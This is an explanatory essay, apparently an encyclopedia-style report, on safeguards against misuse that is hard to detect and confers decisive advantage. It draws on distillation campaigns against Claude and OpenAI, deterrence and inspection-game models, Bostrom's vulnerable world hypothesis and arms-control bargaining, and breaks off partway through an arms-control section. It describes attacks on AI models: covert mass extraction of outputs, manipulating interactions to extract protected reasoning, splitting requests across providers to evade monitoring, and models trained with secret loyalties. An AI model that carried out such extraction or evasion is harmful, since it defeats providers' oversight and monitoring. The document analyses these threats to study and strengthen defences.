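# Safeguards against the misuse of technologies when misuse is hard to detect and gives a decisive advantage

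## What makes some misuse hard to prevent

Misusing a technology means deliberately using it for a purpose that its rules, its provider or the law forbids. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit misuse, such as a lock on a laboratory door or the inspection clauses of an arms treaty. Most safeguards rely on denying people access, catching them, or making them fear punishment. These safeguards are much less effective when the misuse is hard to detect and also gives the misuser such a large lead that nobody can punish them afterwards.

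In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the AI model Claude, accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities into their own models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is illicit when a company covertly collects another company's outputs, on a large scale and without permission, to train a rival model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one of the three laboratories, MiniMax of Shanghai, ran more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, whose networks of fraudulent accounts could mix copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst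 and show its reasoning, which any customer might do. The pattern emerged only when variants of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and described that view of a campaign in progress as unprecedented.

Anthropic is the injured party here, and Fortune (2026) questioned where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. In September 2026, however, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) made the same charge against MiniMax and five other Chinese companies. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also describes how distillation significantly shortens development times and lowers the cost of training a leading model.

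### Why some misuse is hard to detect

Detection probability is the chance that someone notices a given act of misuse and attributes it in time to respond. Suppose monitors notice 80% of cases, identify the culprit in 70% of those, and do so in time to respond in half of the cases where they identify one. The detection probability is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. Several separate factors can lower it.

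Some misuse leaves few traces. Copying information, for example, leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who extracted a model's protected reasoning, the internal working that OpenAI withholds from users. They did this by manipulating ordinary interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database, so an investigator looking for signs of a break-in would have found none. The earliest activity that OpenAI could identify dated from the first week of July.

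Other acts are visible but look like permitted use. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell forbidden use from permitted use, and it was very low for the data-analyst prompt. More surveillance helps little here, because the observer already sees the act but cannot classify it. A stricter filter flags more legitimate uses as misuse (false positives). If one request in 10,000 is misuse, and a filter catches 99% of misuse while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else, a million requests produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

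A misuser can also split a forbidden project into parts that each pass inspection. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one would see the whole. Each firm then holds only part of the evidence, and the firms may be competitors that rarely share customer data. The agencies therefore recommended that model providers and cloud platforms compare what they see.

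Finally, the person misusing a technology may control the checks on it, and better detection doesn't help if the reports go to that person. A security chief who receives the alerts can ignore them, and a chief executive can decide which tests are run. Such a person might even have an AI model trained with a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, and then choose the auditors.

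### What makes an advantage decisive

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that the misuser can resist or escape the penalty others would impose. A tax evader who hides a year's income makes only an ordinary gain, because a court that finds out can take back more than the evader kept. The gain would be decisive if the evader used the money to buy control of the court before being caught.

The term comes from "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead sufficient for complete world domination. The definition used here sets a lower bar, because a company or state can outlast a penalty without dominating anyone. Even with hindsight, people disagree about which leads were decisive. In the online discussion of Bostrom's chapter opened by *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where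 a few hundred men overthrew large empires. Others replied that the conquests owed much to imported disease and large numbers of local allies. The same reader suggested that the first atomic bombs could have given the United States world dominance, and someone objected that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army and industry in 1941–42. A misuser has to decide whether to act without hindsight. Deterrence therefore depends on whether the misuser believes the lead will hold, and a mistaken belief can remove the fear of punishment as thoroughly as a correct one.

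Economists face a version of the same question when they ask whether a technological lead will last. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can replace human labour completely. The income gap between them, in logarithms, is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz),

where Δκ is the gap in capital per head, Δx the gap in the quality of AI technology, Δz the gap in how widely each bloc has deployed it, and α capital's share of output. A lead in technology enters through Δx. If the follower can imitate, Δx shrinks and the leader has enjoyed a temporary first-mover advantage. But better technology may also speed up deployment, deployment may yield experience that improves the technology, and the extra income may pay for more hardware. The gaps then feed one another. Across thousands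 of simulated combinations of assumptions, Sytsma found that both outcomes occur, and that countermeasures by the follower achieve much less once the gap has widened. The model leaves misuse out, so its results concern how long a lead lasts, however the leader came by it. They do give a reason to care about the words "in time" in the definition of detection probability: where gaps feed one another, a discovery that comes a year late may be worth very little.

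By this standard, the copying of Claude was hard to detect but only partly met the condition of giving a decisive advantage. It helped laboratories that were behind narrow the gap, but nothing published so far shows that it made any of them impossible to penalize.

The table sets the two conditions against each other.

| | Ordinary gain | Decisive gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to detect** | A driver speeds past a camera and saves a few minutes. | North Korea tests nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2017, against UN Security Council resolutions. Seismographs pick up every test, but the arsenal shields the country from forcible disarmament. |
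| **Hard to detect** | A student hands in an essay that an AI model wrote. | India makes plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada cuts off nuclear aid afterwards, and India keeps the capability. |

India maintained that its 1974 nuclear explosion was peaceful and broke no promise. As this case shows, parties may dispute what the rules forbid as well as what happened.

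Deterrence prevents misuse by making the expected penalty, which is roughly the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection, larger than the expected gain. A larger penalty can therefore make up for a low probability of detection. Railways that check few tickets, for example, charge fare dodgers many times the price of a journey. But this works only if somebody can impose the penalty, and nobody can impose it on a misuser who has gained a decisive advantage. Misuse that is both hard to detect and decisive is therefore much harder to deter than misuse with only one of these properties.

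### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can intervene at four points: access, use, discovery and response.

A safeguard at the point of access keeps a technology, or its dangerous functions, from people who would misuse it. An access control is a rule or mechanism that determines who may use a technology or particular functions of it, such as an export licence, an identity check or a list of approved laboratories. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, permanently gives up control over access on release.

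Some safeguards work at the point of use, where the technology itself blocks forbidden actions. For example, developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests. They would prefer to remove the dangerous ability altogether, but in Google DeepMind's plan for containing severe harm from advanced AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) judged that this had so far been hard to achieve and might rule out too many legitimate uses.

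Discovery covers monitoring, audits and verification (checking whether parties are following a rule or agreement). Response is what follows discovery, such as closing an account, a prosecution, sanctions, or repairs that limit the damage.

Response is treated separately here because people so often assume it will follow detection. Fred Iklé, a strategist at RAND, argued during the early Cold War that a state tempted to break an arms-control agreement must fear consequences that outweigh its gains, not just detection itself. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, considered four possible consequences: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the position that would have existed without the agreement, and military measures that go further. The military measures are possible only if the injured country is still strong enough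 to carry them out. Four decades later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still regarded what happens after detection as the fundamental question about compliance with arms control.

Lists of AI safeguards tend to include few penalties. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from a research institute for AI governance, covers five practices: filtering dangerous material out of training data, further training the model afterwards, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. None of these is a penalty, and although a company can ban a customer, only a state can prosecute one.

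Measures that control access and use are attractive because they do not require anyone to identify a culprit. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which reports on a simulated society of AI agents, blocking rules stopped every crime they were set to stop. Punishment backed by the best proof the experimenters could supply reduced crime, but it failed to stop the main offender and exposed the agents who had reported it. Although the software could block forbidden actions, it could not determine whether a permitted message would mislead the agent who read it. Low distinguishability therefore weakens prevention too, because a rule cannot block misuse that nobody can recognise in advance.

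### Who the misusers are

Discussions of misuse often assume a large number of weak outsiders: fraudsters, vandals, perhaps a small terrorist group. They have little money or patience, and many give up when misuse stops being easy, so imperfect safeguards can help. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the benefits and drawbacks of releasing open-weight AI, argues that even safeguards a skilled user can remove deter some opportunistic misuse, though they also add friction for defenders who want to use the same model for protective work. Such safeguards are worth having when the misuse they deter, plus any reduction in irreversible harm, outweighs that friction and the benefits forgone. Even then, this is little evidence that they would stop a determined expert.

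Rival organisations and states are few, well funded and persistent, and they treat a safeguard as an engineering problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) recounts that when the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The ban would have stopped a lone fraudster, but for this operation it was a routine expense. Prosecution is also a weak threat when the culprit's own government may approve of the act, so the response has to come through diplomacy, trade measures or retaliation, each of which also hurts the country that uses it.

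Powerful insiders already have the access that access controls are meant to restrict. The software engineer Linwei Ding used access that Google had given him to copy more than two thousand pages of its confidential AI material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), Ding was still at Google in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding had privileged access but no power over the investigation, so the authorities could open a case against him. It is less clear who would have opened one against the head of the company, or against a government using its own AI systems to entrench itself.

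Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Under this definition, the people who set the developer's intent cannot misuse their own system. The broader definition used here counts their use as misuse whenever the law or their organisation's own rules forbid its purpose.

A measure can therefore work well against one group and barely affect another. An identity check deters fraudsters, but a foreign laboratory can get around it for the price of a shell company, and it does not stop the company's own chief executive. The useful measures against insiders divide authority or let outsiders see what the company is doing. Shah and colleagues suggest, for instance, limiting the number of people who can access a model's parameters on their own. Refusal training also helps somewhat against insiders. If a model refuses to help an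 executive seize power, the executive has to ask somebody for an unrestricted version, and if the company's rules require a colleague's approval, at least one other person will know about the request.

### What counts as evidence

Researchers have studied these problems with formal models, case histories, surveys, controlled experiments, the records of deployed AI systems and engineering studies. Their central difficulty is that undetected misuse leaves no record. In models and experiments, researchers can introduce the misuse themselves, but the setting is then artificial. Records include only the misuse that someone detected, and even those cases may be unrepresentative. Anthropic says that the cases it published in September 2026 are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Hidden misuse can also be mistaken for skill. Anthropic argued in February that observers who do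 not know about copying by Chinese laboratories take the laboratories' fast progress as proof that export controls on AI chips have failed. Anthropic supports those controls and has an interest in the argument, but hidden copying would mislead observers in the same way whoever pointed it out.

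## Formal models of deterrence: when the threat of punishment stops working

Formal models don't require a record of past misuse. A modeller sets out what each party wants and can do, then works out what each would choose. The conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions, and much of the dispute over deterrence has been about which assumptions to make.

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money in other ways. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. A government can change what they stand to lose by changing the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment.

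### The threshold for deterrence

Let G be what a misuser gains if nobody detects the misuse, L what the misuser loses if somebody does, and p the detection probability. Assume for now that detection always brings the penalty and that the authorities take back the gain. A misuser who cares only about averages will comply when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

pL ≥ (1 − p)G.

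Adding pG to both sides gives p(G + L) ≥ G, and therefore

p ≥ G/(G + L).

Suppose that L cannot exceed 500, in the same units as the gain. Deterring a gain of 100 then requires a detection probability of 100/600, or about 17%. Deterring a gain of 1,000 requires 1,000/1,500, or about 67%. The detection probability of 28% worked out earlier would deter gains of up to about 194.

Deterrence is harder in Becker's own formula, where a convicted offender keeps the gain and pays a fine f, so deterrence requires pf ≥ G. With fines capped at 500, deterring a gain of 100 requires a 20% chance of conviction, and even certain conviction cannot deter a gain of 1,000. Which formula applies depends on whether anyone can take the gain back. A court can confiscate stolen money, but if it orders a laboratory to delete a model trained on covertly copied outputs, the laboratory still benefits from the time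 it saved and what its engineers learned.

### Why penalties have a ceiling

If penalties had no upper limit, weak detection would hardly matter. Becker showed that when offenders care only about the average outcome, a government can cut the probability of conviction almost to zero, raise the punishment to compensate, and save most of the cost of police and courts. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly.

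Several things limit penalties in practice. A fine cannot take more than the offender owns, and a prison sentence cannot outlast the offender's life. If small offences carry the same penalty as large ones, someone who has already committed a small one has little reason not to commit a large one. Extreme penalties are also hard to defend when detection produces false positives, because some innocent people will receive them. Finally, in Becker's accounting, prison costs society the guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses, whereas a fine costs almost nothing because it only moves money.

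Severity may also be a poor substitute for certainty. Becker cited a common view among judges that the chance of conviction deters more than the length of the sentence, and early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States mostly supported it. In the model, this happens only if offenders like risk. A small chance of a huge penalty can have the same average as a large chance of a modest one, and people who like risk prefer the small chance. If those who seek a decisive advantage also like risk, harsh but unlikely penalties will deter them less than the averages suggest.

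A decisive advantage lowers the ceiling further, because the winner may be beyond punishment. Let s be the chance that anyone can still impose the penalty after detecting the misuse. If nobody can, the misuser keeps the gain. The threshold then becomes

p ≥ G/[s(G + L)].

For a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 500, the required detection probability rises from 67% to 83% when s is 80%. When s is 60%, it is 111%, so even certain detection would not deter. The gain also tends to rise as s falls, because a bigger lead is worth more to the misuser and leaves everyone else less able to respond.

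### When the inspector reacts

Becker's calculation takes the probability of detection as given, but police decide where to patrol partly by looking at where people break the law. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a reasoning opponent like the weather. The name refers to the castaway, who planned as though he were alone until he found a footprint.

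The alternative is an inspection game, in which the misuser and the inspector each choose with the other in mind. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 10 and always catches misuse in time to prevent harm, while uninspected misuse does harm worth 100. As before, the misuser's gain is 100 and the loss is 500. Each cell lists the misuser's payoff first, then the inspector's.

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
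|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | −500, −10 | 100, −100 |
| **Comply** | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

No cell is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the misuser complies, and inspection becomes a waste of money. If the inspector then stops, misuse pays again, and so on round the table. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side acts with a certain probability and neither can do better by changing it. Let q be the probability of inspection. The misuser is indifferent between misusing and complying when

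−500q + 100(1 − q) = 0,

which gives q = 1/6, or about 17%. This is the same figure as the deterrence threshold for a gain of 100. Let v be the probability of misuse. Inspecting costs the inspector 10 whatever happens, and not inspecting costs 100v on average, so the inspector is indifferent when v is 10%.

If the penalty doubles to 1,000, the inspection rate falls to 100/1,100, or about 9%, but the rate of misuse stays at 10% because the penalty does not appear in the inspector's payoffs. Tsebelis proved that in every game with the same ordering of payoffs, a heavier penalty reduces how often the police enforce the law in equilibrium and leaves the frequency of crime unchanged. Rewards for good behaviour have the same effect. Tsebelis accepted that a new penalty may reduce violations at first, but argued that the police then relax and the violations return.

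The rate of misuse in this game is the cost of an inspection divided by the harm it prevents, so halving the cost to 5 halves misuse to 5%. If the model is roughly right, spending money to make detection cheaper would reduce misuse, but harsher sentences would not.

Critics soon questioned the set-up. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), William Bianco argued that the game should be repeated, and Peter Ordeshook argued that two players were too few and that the original contained technical errors. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, obtained the same result in two further models, one where each side is unsure about the other and one where the players have more than two options. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), on tax evasion, calls the result misleading, partly because a mixed equilibrium does not settle how rational players will act. This is a real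 weakness, because at the equilibrium a misuser does equally well by misusing or complying, so self-interest gives them no reason to misuse the technology exactly 10% of the time.

The result also requires that inspection makes misuse unprofitable. That assumption is reasonable for speeding but can fail for misuse that is hard to detect. Suppose the gain is 1,000, the loss if caught is 500, and an inspection catches only half of all misuse. Even under constant inspection, the misuser can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 500 = 250, so misuse is always profitable. The inspector still inspects every time, since preventing half the harm is worth 50 and inspection costs 10, but the misuse continues. A heavier penalty would change this, because once the loss exceeds 1,000, constant inspection makes misuse unprofitable and the mixed equilibrium returns. Tsebelis's argument against relying on penalties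 is therefore weakest where the gain is large and detection is poor, but that is also where the ceiling on penalties is most likely to rule out a large enough penalty.

### Announcing the inspection rate

In the table, both sides choose at the same time. In the 1960s the mathematician Michael Maschler proposed that the inspector move first by publicly committing to an inspection rate, an approach known as inspector leadership. If the inspector in the example announces a rate slightly above one in six, the misuser does strictly better by complying. Misuse falls from 10% to zero, and the inspector's average loss falls from 10 to about 1.7. Heavier penalties also become useful again, because they lower the rate the inspector must announce. With a penalty of 1,000, a rate just above 9% is enough.

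*Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) extended the idea to an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. The inspector uses the same random schedule with or without the commitment, but the commitment makes the other side act legally for as long as inspections remain. If an agency can afford only one visit a year and makes it in March, a misuser who knows this can act safely from April.

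The announcement must also be believable. Once the misuser complies, every inspection finds nothing, so the inspector can save 10 by quietly skipping one. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a book on data verification, examines games in which the inspector credibly announces its strategy in advance. An inspectorate could gain that credibility by choosing sites through a public lottery or by publishing a count of its visits. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) allows for the false alarms that real inspections raise and still finds that, under reasonable assumptions, telling the inspected party about the procedures beforehand leads it to comply.

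Inspector leadership answers Tsebelis's argument well where inspections work and penalties are enforced, but it cannot lower the detection probability needed to deter misuse. If deterring misuse with a gain of 1,000 requires a 67% chance of detection, and the best available inspection catches only half of all misuse, no announced inspection rate will deter it.

The misuser may also move first. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) dismissed this possibility in *Inspection games*, a survey of the field, because nobody can credibly commit in advance to breaking the law. *Commitment versus Flexibility* reopens the question for offences that others can observe and nobody can reverse. The enforcer then decides whether to punish only after seeing the offence. If the enforcer would lose 300 by imposing the penalty and undo only 200 worth of damage, it does better not to punish, and a misuser who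 foresees this has little reason to fear the penalty. Anyone who can keep a project secret until it is finished and irreversible is in this position.

### Competitors who follow each other

So far the misuser has faced only an inspector. Competitors add a different kind of pressure, which economists have studied mainly through doping in sport. Suppose two equally good athletes compete for a prize of 100, and a doped athlete always beats a clean one. Testers catch 10% of dopers, who keep any prize they win but receive a ban that lowers their payoff by 200. The risk of a ban therefore lowers a doper's average payoff by 20. The first number in each cell is athlete A's average payoff and the second is athlete B's.

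| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays clean** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **A dopes** | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

A does better by doping whether B stays clean (80 against 50) or dopes (30 against 0). The same holds for B, so both dope and each ends up with 30, although each would have received 50 in a clean contest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Scientific American's *The Doping Game* (2008) applied it to professional cycling, using illustrative payoffs, and concluded that the incentives alone made cheating rational.

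Doping gains each athlete an extra 50 whatever the other does, so the expected penalty must reach 50 to deter it. If a ban means a loss of 200, testers would need to catch 25% of dopers. The required detection rate rises quickly with the prize, and once the prize exceeds 400, even perfect testing would not be enough because the extra gain from doping is larger than the loss from a ban.

With more competitors, some may dope while others stay clean. *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) extends the game to many players and finds several types of equilibrium. In a version of the example with ten athletes, each can expect 10 if the contest is clean. A single doper would expect 80, so the clean contest is not stable. If four athletes dope, each of them expects 100/4 − 20 = 5. A fifth would only break even, so the other six may as well stay clean,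 and they win nothing. Even the dopers are worse off than in a clean contest. Estimating how many real athletes give in to this pressure requires measured doping rates, which the model does not provide.

A prisoner's dilemma is not enough to show that a practice is misuse, because the same structure can describe behaviour that nobody forbids. Haugen (2023), in *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport*, argues that this is true of ordinary training, where each athlete trains harder because the others do, and all might prefer to train less. The doping game does show that undetected misuse can spread to people who would have kept the rules, and that they need only believe that their rivals are cheating. A laboratory that thinks its competitors are secretly copying a leading model may be tempted to do the same, even if the suspicion is wrong.

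### What changes when the gain comes once

These models assume that misusers respond to costs and benefits and roughly know the probabilities. Many also assume that the situation recurs. Each assumption is less likely to hold when misuse offers a single, irreversible gain.

Rationality is the least troublesome of the three assumptions when many people are involved. Becker assumed only that offences become rarer as the expected punishment rises, not that offenders have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly. If half of a thousand would-be fraudsters misjudge the odds, the threat still deters the other half, and fraud falls. But when only one company or government is in a position to seize a decisive advantage, a single misjudgement decides the outcome, even though that actor may well calculate more carefully than a fraudster.

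A bigger problem is that misusers may not know the probabilities. Drivers learn how often the police stop people on a familiar road, but someone planning a unique act of misuse must guess the chance of being caught. Suppose again that the gain is 1,000 and the loss is 500, and that the true detection probability is 70%, just above the threshold. A misuser who believes it is 60% expects to gain 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 500 = 100 on average, and goes ahead. If the gain were only 100, the same mistake would not matter, because the misuser would still expect to lose 260 on average. When the gain is large, a small underestimate of the detection probability can be enough to make deterrence fail, and people bold enough to attempt misuse may overrate their ability to escape notice.

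Repetition matters most, because it makes up for weak detection. If each offence carries an independent 5% chance of discovery, someone who commits 20 has a 64% chance of being discovered at least once, while someone who needs to offend only once faces a 5% chance. Repetition also gives people something to lose, because a supplier who cheats this year may have no customers next year. Bianco's suggestion of a repeated game helps explain why ordinary deterrence often works better than a single-round model implies. Repetition helps much less against a misuser who, after winning, no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

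A single gain sometimes takes many acts, though. The MiniMax campaign took millions of exchanges, and a secret weapons programme needs staff, materials and buildings over several years. Each step adds a chance of discovery, as long as someone can connect the steps. Deterrence is therefore hardest when a project is short and has few visible stages.

### People whom no penalty deters

In all of these models, the misuser fears some loss. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if people who fear no loss could get hold of a very destructive technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom considers it lucky that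 real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states have limited power to stop crimes before they happen, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people.

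Such a person's G is enormous compared with any L, so the threshold G/(G + L) is close to one. Even certain punishment may not deter them, and the authorities have to stop the act itself. If one person in a million were like this, there would be 8,000 of them among 8 billion people. If all of them tried, and police intercepted 99.9%, eight would still succeed. For a weapon that kills billions in a single use, police would need to intercept about 99.991% of attempts to have an even chance of stopping them all.

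Bostrom therefore considers what near-perfect interception would require. In a scenario called the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems classify what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, Bostrom suggests that states could develop the capability in advance and leave it mostly unused.

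False positives would be a serious problem. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of the population, it would pick out 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people per plotter. Even that ratio would require a false positive rate of about 0.01%.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and gives no overall verdict on surveillance, which could also help despotic governments protect themselves from rebellion. Critics have sometimes read the paper as recommending surveillance, but Bostrom told Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay, the critic accepted that Bostrom offers one reason for surveillance, which other reasons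 could outweigh.

That reason is still open to challenge. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that emergency powers taken in the name of humanity could end up serving a global security elite and entrenching existing hierarchies. The models in this section support their objection to who would run the system. A government that watches everyone else controls both detection and punishment, so p and L are both very low for its own misuse. Bostrom's scenario includes close monitoring of the officers, but somebody has to control that monitoring as well.

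Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance might create the people it is meant to stop. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whom persecution during China's Cultural Revolution turns against humanity. A novel is weak evidence for the size of such an effect, and Bostrom's estimates imply that it might not change the risk much. Because nobody knows how many willing destroyers a given technology would require, Bostrom estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%. By the same reasoning, doubling their number would increase the risk by a similarly modest amount.

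Ćirković also disputes the urn metaphor. He argues that technologies build on one another, so researchers could map where the dangerous ones are likely to lie and steer away from them long before mass surveillance is needed. But the map could itself be dangerous, a dilemma Bostrom also describes in his imagined history where nuclear weapons are easy to make. There, the physicist Leo Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them what they might find.

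Surveillance of individuals would do little to restrain powerful states. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, a technology lets whichever state attacks first destroy its rival and survive. Ordinary governments then have a strong incentive to attack, and their control over their own citizens does not restrain them. Bostrom's answer is effective global governance, and he accepts that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose its will on the rest would be enough. The world would then depend on a state that has a decisive advantage and that no one could punish. The alternative is an agreement between states that can still cheat on one another.

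## Models and comparative data on agreements between rivals

No court can fine a state that breaks an agreement to limit weapons, so the injured side can only end the agreement, arm in response or attack. Rivals seldom agree to halve their forces, though the savings should make arms agreements common. Two equally matched rivals who each halved their forces would remain evenly matched at half the cost, and in 2016 the world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2% of world output, on their armed forces.

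The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) thought this incomplete, because a state that is keeping its word can prove it by allowing inspections. They built a model to explain why states so often refuse them.

### A deal without inspections

In the model, one state could arm and another monitors it. They dispute something worth 1 in each period, such as the income from a territory, and the monitor proposes how to divide it. The arming state can secretly invest in a new weapon, which would let it demand a larger share. Without a deal, it invests, and the monitor must tolerate this, arm in response or attack. Under a deal, the arming state does not invest, and the monitor offers it a more generous share in return.

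Suppose that the monitor has no inspectors and relies on spies and satellites. A deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

- δ is how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret investment produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two sides together gain from having a deal.
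- k is the cost of one period of investment.
- W is what the arming state can expect from then on if it gets the weapon.
- V is what it can expect if the monitor catches it and the deal ends.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat for one period, which equals the discounted gain from success, W − V, times the chance of success, minus the cost. The left-hand side is the most the arming state can lose by cheating. The monitor can offer that state up to the whole surplus as a reward for compliance, and can withdraw the reward if the weapon appears or if the monitor detects a failed attempt.

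Suppose δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and S = 3. For a gain of 6, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.47. The left-hand side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 3 = 0.285 + 2.565τ, so τ must be at least about 7%. The table shows the detection required for a larger gain and for a smaller surplus.

| | Gain of 6 | Gain of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **Surplus of 3** | 7% | 41% |
| **Surplus of 1** | 44% | Impossible (144%) |

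These probabilities are for a single period. If a state kept investing until it succeeded or was caught, a monitor with a 7% chance of detecting it in each period would have a 39% chance of catching it before it succeeded, and a monitor with a 41% chance in each period would have a 78% chance. The required probability of detection also rises when the state is likely to succeed sooner. If λ doubles to 0.2, the probability required for a gain of 6 and a surplus of 3 rises from 7% to 21%.

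The impossible case occurs because the periods are long. The arming state has one chance in ten of gaining 15 before anyone can react, and it has so little surplus to lose that it would take that chance even if detection were certain. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short. Dividing each period into ten lowers λ and k to about 0.01 and raises δ to about 0.995, and the deal then holds with a 13% chance of detection in each short period. Checking and reacting ten times as often can therefore sustain a deal that would fail under slow monitoring, even if the slow monitoring were perfect.

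The model also assumes that success becomes public at once, because a state with a new weapon wants its rivals to know about it when they bargain. This assumption fits a bomb better than a covertly copied AI model, whose owner may prefer to keep it secret. If success stayed hidden, the monitor would keep rewarding a state that had already cheated, and deterrence would be harder than the formula implies.

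### The transparency–security trade-off

If spies and satellites cannot detect enough, the arming state can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found that if inspection revealed whether the state was arming and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however large the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, the monitoring state would be no worse off than without a deal, because it would see any arming immediately and could respond in the same way. Both sides would also save the cost of arming and conflict.

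Inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden missiles also see its defences, its layout and the condition of its other weapons. Inspection that reveals enough to catch cheating may therefore make the inspected state easier to attack, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off. Suppose a deal needs inspections with at least a 41% chance of detecting cheating, but the monitor would learn so much from any inspection with more than a 30% chance that it would rather attack than keep the deal. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides.

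The severity of the trade-off depends on what else is near the activity that inspectors need to see. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are few and large, and they work slowly, so inspectors can watch them without touring the rest of the country. Assembling the material into a bomb is quick, needs little space, and can pass for conventional explosives testing at many military bases. A ban on assembly would therefore need far more intrusive inspection than a ban on production. Secretive states also have more to lose from inspection than open ones, where newspapers have already published much of what an inspector would learn.

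A refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out in an online appendix that, in the equilibrium without a deal, the monitor already knows the other state is arming, yet that state still keeps inspectors out, purely to protect its position in a conflict.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the model in three very different settings, looking at what governments believed they could detect and what they feared inspectors would learn.

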